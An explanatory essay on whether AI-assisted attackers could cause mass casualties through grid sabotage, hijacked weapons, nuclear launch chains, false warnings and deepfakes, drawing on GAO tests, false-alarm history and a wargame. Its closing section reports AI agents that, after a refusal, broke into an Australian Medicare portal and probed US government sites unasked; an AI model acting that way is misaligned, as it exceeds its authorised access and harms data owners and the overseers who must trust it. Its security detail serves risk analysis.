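The modellers started from a baseline without useful AI and asked how each of these quantities would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular hacking tests. They then ran thousands of simulations to combine the answers and their uncertainty. They did this for the best AI of October 2025 and for a future AI that could solve every test they used. Today's models are much better than those of October 2025, so the first set of estimates is out of date.

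Two of the nine scenarios involve sabotage of an electricity grid. In the smaller one, attackers break into a regional utility with about half a million customers and cut off tens of thousands of them for several hours to several days. If they cut off 50,000 customers, or about 125,000 people, one or two people would die at New York's death rate, about three at Texas's, and about 1,000 at the rate in the Phoenix simulation. The weather could therefore affect the death toll more than any help AI gives the attacker, but Murray and colleagues measured harm in dollars, so their results do not show this.

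Murray and colleagues also model the attackers as "leading cyber-capable institutions", such as Sandworm, rather than novices, so the model may overstate a novice's chance of success. It may also understate the harm a successful attack would do, because these attackers want to keep the damage below the level that would provoke full-scale retaliation, while someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible would not limit it.

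The grid estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five imaginary experts, and one real expert checked its answers for implausible values. The modellers used the same method for every scenario except ransomware attacks on small companies, for which nine cybersecurity specialists estimated the effect of AI. Where the modellers could compare the two sets of estimates, the specialists expected AI to increase the total risk much more than Claude did, in some cases over ten times as much. The grid estimates may therefore be too low. However, they also ignore any improvement in defences, which would make them too high. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

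They also explain why their method can't easily be applied to novices. Their example is script kiddies attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant, which they assume nobody does at present. With no attackers, the expected damage without AI is zero, and multiplying it by any effect of AI still gives zero. Someone would therefore have to guess how many novices would start trying once they could. The attacks on small water systems give a starting point for badly protected targets, but there is nothing comparable for attacks that could kill dozens of people.

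## Could an outsider take control of a weapon and fire it?

Someone who could aim and fire a weapon over a network could kill people directly, without having to make a gas tank burst or a power grid fail. Test teams have taken control of American weapon systems with simple tools, though often with information and access that an outsider would lack. No hacker is publicly known to have fired someone else's missile. A nuclear launch also requires secret codes, so a novice with AI has almost no chance of causing one directly. A state would have a better chance, but it would more likely want to stop an enemy's missiles than to launch them.

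### What the Pentagon's testers could do

The best public evidence on conventional weapons comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviews tests from 2012 to 2017 without naming the weapons, most of which were still in development. In one test, a two-person team got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team put a message on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to keep operating. A third took over the operators' terminals and could see what the operators saw and manipulate the system.

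Most of the methods were basic. Several teams used free software or looked up factory passwords on the internet, and one guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. One weapon still had 19 of the 20 flaws that an earlier assessment had found, and the testers used them to take control. Operators often noticed nothing, and one team worked undetected for several weeks. Another team disabled a system by rebooting it, and the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal.

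A novice with an AI agent could probably do many of these things today, if the agent could reach the weapon. Some programme officials told GAO that the tests were unrealistic because the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that this help makes up for the testers having less time and money than a capable enemy. Most tests lasted days or weeks, and one team had only 41 hours, whereas a determined state could spend years on a target.

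That is a good answer about states. An AI agent can give a novice some of a state's patience, but it can't study a system it can't reach. At least one of the weapons kept out remote users satisfactorily, but not insiders or people physically close to it.

GAO describes no test in which anyone fired a weapon. Someone who controls a screen may still need a crew to load the weapon, arm it or release a mechanical safety catch. In 2015 a German trade magazine claimed that a German Patriot missile battery in Turkey had carried out "unexplained" commands, but Germany's defence ministry rejected the report.

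Outsiders can learn little from later reports. In 2021 GAO examined five weapon contracts and found that three had contained no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, has since lost staff. It oversaw 173 weapon programmes in May 2025, but dropped 90 of them after an order from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of these programmes, but the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) still describes the office's mission as ensuring adequate testing. Ending oversight may let an enemy find a weapon's flaws before the Pentagon does, though it does not make the weapon itself less secure.

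A single conventional missile can cause mass casualties. An American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, and Iran shot down a Ukrainian one in 2020, killing 176. Both governments said the crews that fired had mistaken the airliner for a threat. An attacker might therefore find it easier to fool a crew than to take over its launcher.

### Drones are the easiest case

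Drones are easier to take over than most weapons because they usually depend on radio links and satellite navigation. In 2009 American officials disclosed that militants in Iraq had recorded video from Predator drones using a program that cost $26, though they could not steer the drones. In 2012 a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys steered a small civilian drone by sending it false navigation signals at a test site in New Mexico. Iran claimed to have captured a secret American surveillance drone in a similar way in 2011, but American officials disputed this.

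Russia and Ukraine now jam each other's drones and send them false signals every day. Most of these attacks make a drone crash or lose its way, which takes much less control than sending it to a chosen target. They also usually require radio equipment within range, so an AI model on a home computer is not enough. Both armies control some drones through fibre-optic cables, so radio signals cannot hijack them.

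Even a successful hijacking would rarely kill dozens of people, because most small drones carry little explosive. An intrusion into a system that directs hundreds of drones would be far more dangerous, because it could affect many of them at once. But the attacker would have to break into a military network, and the public demonstrations did not involve one.

### How a nuclear launch order travels

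No country is known to have a button that fires its nuclear missiles. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, by Herbert Lin, a Stanford specialist in cyber policy, explains that a leader's order passes down a human chain of command, which is meant to carry out genuine orders and stop all others. Lin has also argued that any modern "button" is a chain of digital steps. Pressing it only sends a request to a computer, and the software determines what happens. An attacker might therefore be able to interfere at a later step without reaching the leader.

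Outsiders know more about the American launch chain than any other. It begins with the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's approval. The barrier at this step is the president's judgement, which an attacker could try to mislead with a false warning.

The president then proves his identity to a military command centre by reading out a code from a card that he should always carry. General Hugh Shelton, America's most senior officer under President Clinton, wrote that the card once went missing for months. AI can now imitate a president's voice, but an impostor would also need the code and would have to make the call appear to come from the right place.

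Next, the command centre sends the crews a short encoded order by several routes, including cables, satellites and radio. Encryption protects the order, and the most sensitive networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet. Malware can still cross an air gap. Stuxnet did so to reach Iran's centrifuges, and Andrew Futter (2016), in *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, recounts how an infected USB stick let intruders into classified American military networks in 2008.

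Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, gave a more direct example. He wrote that a Pentagon review in the 1990s found a way for hackers to break into a naval radio transmitter in Maine and send submarines a launch order. The Navy then gave crews new procedures for checking orders. If his account is right, an outsider could have reached the launch chain, but the Pentagon found the weakness before any outsider did.

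When an order arrives, the crew compares it with codes kept under lock. Under the two-person rule, no officer can act alone. In a missile base's underground control centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, and normally a second crew elsewhere has to do the same. The rule depends on disciplined people, and in 2014 the Air Force suspended more than 90 missile officers over cheating in proficiency tests. The rule protects against a rogue officer much better than against a perfectly forged order, which both officers would obey.

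The last barrier is on the weapons themselves. Many have coded locks, called permissive action links, that prevent anyone from arming them without a code the crew does not normally hold. Blair said that in the 1970s the Air Force had set the equivalent code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, but the Air Force denies this. The BBC reported in 2007 that British submarines had no such lock, so their officers could fire without a code from London. Many warheads also have sensors that let them arm only after detecting the forces of a real flight, so a hacker could not simply make one explode in its silo.

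In March 2022, India accidentally fired a missile with no nuclear warhead, which crashed in Pakistan and hurt nobody. Heeley's *Can You Hack a Nuke?* cites Indian defence sources who said that someone would have had to bypass several software locks and insert two keys. India first blamed a technical fault, then human error, and dismissed several officers. The accident showed that people can get past several barriers by mistake, but those responsible already had the keys and access that an outsider would have to obtain.

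### Why stopping a launch is easier than causing one

Futter, a British scholar of nuclear strategy, distinguishes enabling attacks, which try to cause a nuclear launch or explosion, from disabling attacks, which try to prevent one. Hackers could try to enable a launch by taking control of a weapon, sending a false order or faking a warning. They could try to disable weapons by sabotaging them or cutting their communications.

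Each kind of attack exploits one side of what the political scientist Peter Feaver called the "always/never" dilemma. Leaders want nuclear weapons to always work when they give the order and never work otherwise. Extra locks and checks make an unauthorised launch less likely, but they also add parts that could fail during an authorised one.

A simple calculation shows how much this can favour disabling attacks. Suppose a launch depends on six independent parts, and an attacker has a 10% chance of taking control of each. If the attacker needs all six to cause a launch but only one to prevent it, the chance of causing a launch is one in a million and the chance of preventing one is 47%. Real systems have backups, so breaking one part is often not enough, and a forged order might work on several parts at once. But an attacker still has to get far more things right to cause a launch than to prevent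 one.

Futter calls a nuclear launch or explosion caused by hackers the least likely but worst outcome. In NTI's interview *Cyber Threats to Nuclear Weapons*, he said we must assume it is possible, though "very, very unlikely". He thinks the most capable hackers work for states, which have little reason to want a launch and would rather stop an opponent's weapons from working. In *Hacking The Bomb*, he expects terrorists to prefer attacks that cause a launch or explosion, but mostly indirect ones, because deceiving people is easier and cheaper than breaking into a weapon.

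But the 2016 paper also describes a growing likelihood that hackers could interfere with nuclear systems, including by triggering their use. In the interview, he said he was surprised at how confident officials in several countries were that nobody could hack their systems. Much of the evidence is secret, so outsiders cannot check whether the officials' confidence is justified or his estimate is right.

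### The missiles that went silent

On 23 October 2010, launch officers at Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for about 45 minutes. Investigators blamed a dislodged circuit card and found no sign of an attack. Heeley reports that officials said they could still have launched the missiles through backup systems, and that about 400 others were working normally.

Blair was more worried about a launch that nobody had ordered. Crews normally monitor their missiles and can cancel an unauthorised launch attempt, but they can do neither if they lose contact with the missiles. He warned that hackers might have been able to exploit such a loss of contact, for instance through the cables that run for thousands of miles under the missile fields, or through the radio receivers that let aircraft launch the missiles in an emergency. According to the Center for Arms Control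 and Non-Proliferation, the retired general James Cartwright, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also warned in 2015 that someone who hacked the missiles' control centre could launch them remotely.

The outage is only weak evidence for these warnings. It removed one safeguard, but an attacker would still have needed a valid launch command and a way to deliver it before contact returned. The fault looked more like an attack that disables missiles than one that launches them, since it only interrupted communications. Its scale is more worrying, because one loose part affected 50 missiles at once.

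A flaw from the 1960s supports Blair better. According to the journalist Eric Schlosser, whom Futter cites, a series of power surges could have imitated the electrical pulses of a launch command and launched up to 50 missiles by accident. Nobody would have had to steal a code or deceive an officer, because the flaw lay in a digital step that came after the human ones. Lin's point about buttons is a reason to look for this kind of weakness.

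### The bet on undiscovered flaws

James Gosler was a security specialist at Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers parts of American nuclear weapons. He argued that nobody can certify that a complex component is free of flaws. In experiments at Sandia in the 1980s, he hid flaws in computer programs, and expert reviewers failed to find them.

Testing can rarely prove that a system has no flaws left. A component with only 100 on-off memory cells has 2^100 possible states, or about 10^30, and a machine that checked a billion every second would take about 40 trillion years to check them all. Engineers can prove some properties of simple designs mathematically without checking every state, which is a good reason to follow Futter's advice to keep nuclear systems simple.

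According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Pentagon advisory board reported in 2013 that nobody had fully assessed most American nuclear systems for weaknesses to a determined cyberattack. Gosler co-chaired the study. General Robert Kehler, who then commanded American nuclear forces, said he knew of no significant vulnerability that worried him, but admitted that "we don't know what we don't know".

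Governments that rely on such systems are therefore betting that nobody will find and use the remaining flaws. Thomas Fraise, a scholar of nuclear policy, argued in 2026 that models such as Claude Mythos Preview make this bet riskier. Finding serious flaws used to take scarce experts a long time, but a model can search continuously and at much lower cost.

By making hidden flaws easier to find, AI could greatly raise the risk over a weapon's lifetime. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system with 20 hidden flaws serves for 30 years, and that an enemy has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding each flaw in any given year. The chance that the enemy finds at least one is 1 − 0.999^600, or about 45%. If AI makes each discovery ten times as likely, the chance is over 99%. The enemy might still be unable to use the flaw to cause a launch, but the government could no longer count on every flaw staying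 hidden.

Fraise's argument is strongest for software that a model can examine. GAO found that many weapon systems use commercial and open-source programs, and Britain chose a version of Windows for its nuclear-armed submarines. An attacker can study widely sold software at home. The argument is much weaker for secret, custom launch software, because a model can't search code it doesn't have.

AI also helps defenders. A government can have its own models search its secret code for flaws, while its enemies mostly cannot. On nuclear systems, this could give defenders an advantage that they lack on ordinary software. But they also have to repair the flaws they find, which can take a long time, as with the weapon that had 19 uncorrected flaws.

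### What a model could do without the code, the hardware or a way in

Suppose a lock requires a random 12-digit code and shuts down after ten wrong attempts. Anyone guessing has a one-in-100-billion chance of opening it, and an AI model would have no better odds. The model would instead have to get the code from someone who has it or find a flaw in the equipment that checks the code, which usually requires access to that equipment or a good copy of it.

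A model can break into an ordinary network much more easily because it can learn from the error messages it gets back, which a remote agent would not receive from an air-gapped launch system. The attacker could prepare malware in advance and hope that someone carries it inside, but the malware would have to work on unfamiliar equipment without further help.

An insider could bring malware in, knowingly or not. Futter thinks people are often the easiest target, and AI can help an attacker by writing persuasive messages to them. But opening an infected file infects the machine being used, which is unlikely to be the one that sends launch orders. A willing insider would be more useful, but the two-person rule exists to stop such a person from acting alone.

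Attackers could compromise a weapon through its suppliers before it is finished. Hackers who tampered with updates from the software company SolarWinds in 2020 got into networks at the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads. American officials blamed Russian intelligence and said the intruders had reached only business networks. Futter warns that attackers could also hide malware in a submarine's systems during construction or maintenance in port, and that some countries use foreign hardware and software in their most sensitive systems. A state can recruit people inside suppliers and wait years for a component to enter service, but a novice would find either very hard.

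Modernising nuclear systems may give attackers more openings, because newer systems do more but contain more software, and therefore probably more flaws. The researcher Matt Korda told Heeley that hacking nuclear systems 50 or 60 years ago would have been like "hacking a typewriter". Kehler told Congress in 2013 that old, hard-wired connections still made outside attacks very difficult.

However, they do not have to be online. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* records that the programme developing a new American nuclear cruise missile reported working in an air-gapped environment because this made it harder to keep a continuous digital record of the design. Such inconveniences give engineers a constant reason to connect more systems, so an air gap lasts only while people are willing to accept them.

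### What this means for novices and for states

A novice is so unlikely to launch a nuclear weapon directly that better AI hacking alone should not change the estimate much. A model could read public documents, find flaws in commercial software and attack a contractor's office network, but none of this would provide a valid order or control of a launch system. OpenAI's Critical cyber level includes the case of a lone hacker attacking military systems. That hacker would find conventional weapons and support networks much easier targets than nuclear launch systems.

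The risk from conventional weapons is higher because some have had default passwords, commercial software and poor monitoring. A novice might plausibly interfere with a badly protected drone or disrupt a military network. Killing dozens of people would still require a loaded weapon, control over where it is aimed, and a crew or mechanism that let it fire. A public test in which an AI agent got from an outside connection to control of live firing, without privileged access, would be a strong reason to raise the estimate.

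A state can overcome more of these barriers. It can buy or steal the equipment, build a replica, plant flaws through a supplier and recruit insiders, and AI could then speed up the technical work. A launch caused by another state therefore cannot be ruled out. But the attacking state would have to want the launch, and a state that might be the target has strong reasons not to. A third country hoping to start a war between two rivals might want one, though it would risk retaliation if either rival discovered its role.

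Disabling a weapon is much more plausible than taking control of it and firing it. Futter notes suspicions that American cyberattacks caused some of North Korea's failed missile tests, although nobody outside government has confirmed this. A disabling attack might kill nobody by itself, but it could still lead to a launch. Chatham House's *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons* points out that a state may not know whether someone has compromised its systems. In a crisis, a leader who fears that the missiles will soon stop working has a reason to fire them before that happens.

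Nearly all the public detail is about the United States, with some about Britain. The locks on Pakistani and North Korean weapons may be stronger than outsiders think, or much weaker. Futter worries most about South Asia, where India and Pakistan are so close together that either would have very little time to find out whether a launch was deliberate.

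## Could false signals or a misread cyberattack start a nuclear war?

Someone who cannot launch a nuclear missile might still deceive a government into launching its own. Codes and locks offer no protection against this, because the government would be giving a genuine order for a false reason. A novice with AI almost certainly could not make early-warning sensors show a false missile attack, but could fake a minister's voice or a news story, or break into a badly protected government website. These acts are unlikely to start a war in peacetime, but they would be much more dangerous in a crisis between nuclear powers, when leaders half expect an attack and have little time to check what they hear.

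### How a warning reaches a leader

The United States uses two kinds of sensor to confirm a missile attack, as Jason Fritz explains in *Hacking Nuclear Command and Control* (2009), a paper for an international commission on nuclear disarmament. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines soon after launch, and ground radars detect the missile some minutes later, once it has climbed above the horizon. The United States uses both because they detect different things and so rarely make the same mistake.

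People then have to decide what the signals mean. Fritz quotes the former launch officer Bruce Blair, who wrote in 2003 that American warning crews had three minutes to judge whether the first signs of an attack were real. They made such judgements every day, because missile tests, satellite launches, wildfires and reflected sunlight can look suspicious. If they expected a strike, the president would hear a 30-second briefing on retaliation options and have a few minutes to choose one.

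A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes much less. A US president does not have to respond before the missiles land, since American submarines at sea would survive to retaliate. The pressure to decide early comes from the fear that an attack could destroy the missiles on land and kill the people who could order their use.

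India and Pakistan would have only a few minutes to react. Fritz thought that Pakistan might lack advanced early warning. A country without early-warning sensors can't get false alarms from them, but its leaders rely more on phone calls, intelligence reports and the news, which are easier to fake.

### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the headquarters of North American air defence in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got onto the live system. Fighters took off, as did the president's flying command post, though the president was not aboard. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, learned that none of them had detected anything, and ended the alert after about six minutes.

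A faulty computer chip that cost less than a dollar caused the next serious alarm, on 3 June 1980. Screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the country's bombers and land-based missiles, showed two incoming missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. But different command centres saw different numbers of missiles, and the sensors had again detected none. The same chip caused another alarm three days later.

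The Soviet Union's best-known false alarm came from satellite sensors that registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov's system reported five American missiles at its highest level of confidence, according to Nazir and Imtiaz in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*. Petrov reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles. Ground radars never detected any incoming missiles. Petrov could not have launched anything himself. If he had passed the warning on as real, his superiors might also have doubted it, but they would have had less time to do so.

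In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian research rocket and thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the crews. According to Fritz, Russia activated all three of the briefcases through which its leaders can authorise a nuclear launch, and took eight minutes to identify the rocket correctly. The rocket was flying away from Russia. Some specialists doubt that Russia came close to firing.

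Only the 1995 alarm is known to have reached a leader who could order a launch. It is therefore the only known case for judging how a leader might respond to a false missile warning, and it happened when relations between Russia and the West were unusually good.

### What a deceiver would have to fake

The errors of 1979 and 1980 arose in computers between the sensors and the screens, and a hacker might try to create similar errors there. But false information on a screen would fool people only until somebody contacted the sensor stations. To fool them for longer, an attacker would also have to falsify the sensor data or block that contact. Fritz imagined a false alarm followed by a second attack that stops operators from checking the alarm.

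He thought the deception would have to hold up for only about 15 minutes, but people explained the accidents of 1979 and 1995 in less time than that. The false missiles would also have to move as real ones do, appear on radar at the right moment, and form an attack that an enemy might plausibly launch. Petrov distrusted a warning of a five-missile strike, which suggests that a technically perfect forgery could fail because it made no military sense.

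Requiring warnings from two kinds of sensor protects much better against accidents than against deliberate deception. Suppose satellites and radars each produce one false alarm a year, lasting an hour, at random times. The two alarms would overlap by chance about once in 4,400 years, but someone who controlled both systems could trigger them together at any time.

Controlling both is far beyond a novice. Fritz considered a false signal "relatively easy" to create from inside a warning system, but he acknowledged that these systems are probably on closed networks and that the real difficulty is getting in. Creating the signal also seems harder than he suggested, because it would have to closely match a real attack. As with launch systems, a novice's AI model would lack access and a copy of the software to practise on. A state capable of faking an attack would have little reason to convince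 an enemy that missiles were coming.

### Deceiving the people who decide

It is much easier to fake what leaders hear from other sources. Fritz suggested that during a large terrorist attack, someone could post false claims of responsibility or declarations of war on government websites, send emails from officials' accounts, and cut communications between the two states. He thought a sophisticated combination of conventional terrorism and hacking might cause a nuclear launch without anyone entering a command centre.

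His precedents are much milder. In June 1998, weeks after India tested nuclear weapons, hackers put a picture of a mushroom cloud on the website of its main nuclear research centre. In 2007, while Estonia was under cyberattack, somebody planted a forged apology from the prime minister on his party's website. Neither incident led to fighting.

A forged statement did more damage in the Gulf in May 2017, when hackers planted inflammatory remarks attributed to Qatar's ruler on the website of the country's state news agency. Qatar denied them within hours, but within two weeks Saudi Arabia and three other countries had cut diplomatic ties with it. These governments had long-standing complaints against Qatar and may have wanted only an excuse, which a fake can provide even to leaders who do not believe it.

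The closest precedent for a nuclear crisis started by a false signal is a hoax phone call. In November 2008, while gunmen were still attacking Mumbai, someone pretending to be India's foreign minister called Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the call bypassed the usual checks and that Pakistan put its air force on high alert. The crisis passed after diplomats spoke to the real minister, who denied making the call. Dawn later named the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a convicted militant using a mobile phone in a Pakistani prison. If Dawn's account is right, he caused the alert without any hacking or AI.

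Pakistan's defence minister fell for a cruder fake in December 2016. A website had invented a story in which an Israeli minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. The story even named the wrong man as Israel's defence minister. The Pakistani minister replied on Twitter that Israel had forgotten Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said the quotation was false, and the exchange ended there. If the two countries had already been close to war, his reply could have looked like a genuine threat.

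AI makes such fakes cheaper to make and more convincing. Erin Dumbacher warned in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025, reprinted by QOSHE) that a deepfake, a realistic but false video, image or recording, could convince a leader that a first strike was under way. She cited a 2022 video in which President Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainians to put down their weapons, and a 2023 fake in which President Putin seemed to declare a full mobilisation. Neither changed the course of the war. The Zelensky video was clumsy, and the Ukrainian government had warned people to expect something like it.

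More recent fakes have targeted officials directly. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, someone used an imitation of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to try to get information from his counterparts. A caller who only wanted to frighten a foreign leader would not need launch codes.

Dumbacher also fears that an AI system used by intelligence services could raise a false alarm about an enemy's mobilisation. This could give a novice a way to mislead leaders that the Mumbai caller did not have. If analysts use AI to summarise thousands of public reports, someone could fill the internet with false ones without contacting an official. Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026) warns that synthetic content could shape early assessments in a nuclear crisis. Good analysts would check satellites and intercepted messages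 for confirmation, but they may have little time, and early impressions can be hard to correct.

Governments spread falsehoods too. In October 2022, Russia's defence minister phoned several Western counterparts and claimed that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material. Polina Sinovets argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that this campaign risked a war between Russia and NATO. Western governments rejected the claim, and international inspectors found no sign of such work at the sites Russia had named. The inspections took days, which leaders would not have during a missile alert.

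### What a novice could fake now

On 13 January 2018, an emergency worker in Hawaii misunderstood a drill and sent a warning of an incoming missile to phones across the state. The authorities took 38 minutes to send a correction, longer than a missile from North Korea would have taken to arrive. Many people took shelter, but military commanders knew within minutes that their sensors had detected nothing. A false public alert is therefore unlikely to make the country that receives it fire back. An enemy that saw Americans taking cover might be more easily fooled into thinking the United States was about to strike first.

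A naval incident could start with false ship positions. In 2017, false satellite signals made about 20 ships in the Black Sea appear to be at an airport. In June 2021, public tracking websites showed a British destroyer, HMS Defender, and a Dutch frigate approaching Russia's naval base in Crimea, while webcams showed both ships moored in Odesa. Nobody has established who faked the tracks. Days later, Defender did sail through waters near Crimea that Russia claims, and Russia said it had fired warning shots. Navies also have radar, so a false track would probably not fool them for long, but it might fool journalists and the public.

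Radiation readings can also cause alarm. When Russian troops seized the Chernobyl site in February 2022, public monitors there showed sharp increases in radiation. Ukrainian officials attributed the increases to contaminated dust stirred up by military vehicles, but some scientists later calculated that dust could not explain them. The security researcher Ruben Santamarta argued that patterns in the data suggested manipulation, though nobody has proved it. When each side in a war accuses the other of planning a nuclear incident, a false reading could seem to confirm the accusation.

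| What someone might fake | Could a novice with AI do it? | How officials could check |
|---|---|---|
| News story, voice or video | Yes | Call the person concerned |
| Public missile alert | Only if the alert system is badly protected | Ask military warning centres |
| Ship positions on public websites | Probably | Radar, or the ship itself |
| Satellite navigation signals | Unlikely without radio equipment nearby | Other navigation instruments |
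| Public radiation readings | Perhaps, if the monitoring network is badly protected | Other monitors or inspectors |
| Missiles on early warning sensors | Almost certainly not | A different kind of sensor |

These are rough judgements, because nobody has tested novices on most of these tasks. AI helps most with the fakes in the first row, which are also the easiest to expose if officials can reach the right person.

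### When a real intrusion looks like the start of a war

A government might also misread a real intrusion. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist, argued in *Cyber Warfare and Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) that a state which discovers an intruder in its nuclear command system may be unable to tell spying from preparation for an attack. Both start by gaining access, and software planted to collect information might later do damage, so in a crisis leaders may prepare for an attack.

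The intruder may not know that the system has a nuclear role. American early warning satellites also watch for the shorter-range missiles used in conventional wars. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and Fritz noted in 2009 that China placed nuclear and conventional missiles side by side. Someone trying to disrupt a conventional war could therefore appear to be disabling a country's nuclear forces.

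Nuclear doctrines increase this risk. In 2018 the United States said it might consider a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks, including attacks on its nuclear command and warning systems. Russia's 2020 doctrine contained a similar condition for attacks that would undermine its ability to retaliate. Both statements were probably meant to deter such attacks, and neither commits a leader to use nuclear weapons. But a government that finds an intruder in these systems has to consider whether the intrusion is the kind of attack its doctrine describes.

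Finding out who is behind a cyberattack can take much longer than leaders have in a crisis. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into unclassified Pentagon networks, and officials suspected Iraq. Investigators eventually traced the attack to two California teenagers and an Israeli teenager who had coached them. So even before AI, officials could mistake young amateurs for a hostile state. But the United States did not attack Iraq over the intrusion, and investigators had weeks to find the teenagers.

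Attackers can also plant false clues. Malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained code that seemed to point to North Korea, but the United States and Britain later blamed Russian military intelligence. When a third party tries to set two states against each other, strategists call it catalytic war. Fritz imagined terrorists controlling computers in China to attack Russia with American weapons, so that each government blamed the wrong enemy. This scenario is very unlikely because it requires control of a nuclear weapon. It would be much easier for a third party to leave signs of a Chinese intrusion on an American network.

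However, an intrusion by itself rarely forces a government to decide within minutes. It can disconnect the affected computers, investigate, and respond weeks later. Blaming the wrong attacker would be far more dangerous if the intrusion disabled warning systems or coincided with something that looked like a missile.

### Wargames with 580 players

Researchers can't experiment with real nuclear crises, so *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame. Between 2018 and 2020, the researchers ran it with 580 players in 115 teams, mostly in the United States but also in Norway, Argentina, Thailand and online. The players included students, naval officers, technologists, nuclear experts and a former head of state. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour.

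In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up a revolt and took over a border region. In the second, it invaded and considered being the first to use nuclear weapons. Each team wrote a plan, choosing from 16 actions such as diplomacy, air strikes, cyberattacks and nuclear attack.

The researchers randomly gave some teams an exploit that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons for a time. They told other teams that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. The remaining teams got both the exploit and the warning, or neither.

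| What the team was told | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| We have an exploit, and so do they | 38% | 11% |
| Only we have an exploit | 41% | 21% |
| Only they have an exploit | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side has one | 28% | 0% |

Schneider and colleagues found no sign that vulnerable teams fired early for fear of losing the ability to fire. Among players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second thought it made them more restrained about using nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work.

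Teams that had an exploit were more aggressive. In the second scenario, 82% of teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92% of teams that had an exploit and were also vulnerable themselves. Many combined it with plans to destroy the neighbour's nuclear weapons by other means. Over 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. The briefing warned players that nobody knew how long the exploit's effect would last, but they trusted it far more than the briefing justified.

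About eight teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them were among the 50 that had an exploit in the second scenario. If the exploit made no difference, the chance that they would all fall in that group would be roughly 0.4%, so the exploit probably mattered. None of the 23 teams with only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons, but this is weaker evidence that a vulnerability is harmless, because it is consistent with a true rate as high as 12%.

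Some vulnerable teams also reacted in ways that could later cause an accidental launch. To keep a cyberattack from preventing retaliation, they gave lower-ranking commanders the power to launch or planned to automate the response. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the enemy had attacked only the command system, so an intruder who did not mean to start a war could trigger a launch.

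Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit stronger than a real one is likely to be. The game was also simpler than a real crisis, because each team made one plan per scenario and no opponent replied. Only 16% of players had specific nuclear expertise, and 71% were American. More importantly for false signals, every team knew who its enemy was, had plenty of time to talk, and never had to judge within minutes whether a missile warning was real. The wargame is better evidence of how states might use hacking than of whether an outsider could deceive them. By finding more flaws, AI could put more states in the position of the overconfident teams.

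### Intruders that nobody sent

In 2026 governments faced intrusions by AI agents as well as by states and criminals. On 19 June an OpenAI agent was researching Australian medical spending when a government health institute refused it some data. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent then hacked into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, though nobody had told it to. It copied non-public data, read internal files and created a small test file on the server. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that this might be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

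OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, but the company didn't email the Australian agency responsible until 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion. The email went to an address for public tips, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The government had not detected the breach before OpenAI disclosed it. OpenAI has since begun monitoring its models in real time, and it reported another case of improper access to New South Wales within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). That is much faster, but still far too slow for a missile alert.

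In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on American government websites. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reported that agents found keys that gave access to Department of Education data, and that they took public information from the financial regulator and reposted it elsewhere. The evaluation company Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department site, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* reported that Transluce also found suspicious activity on sites of the Justice and Commerce departments and five states, but could not link all of it to OpenAI.

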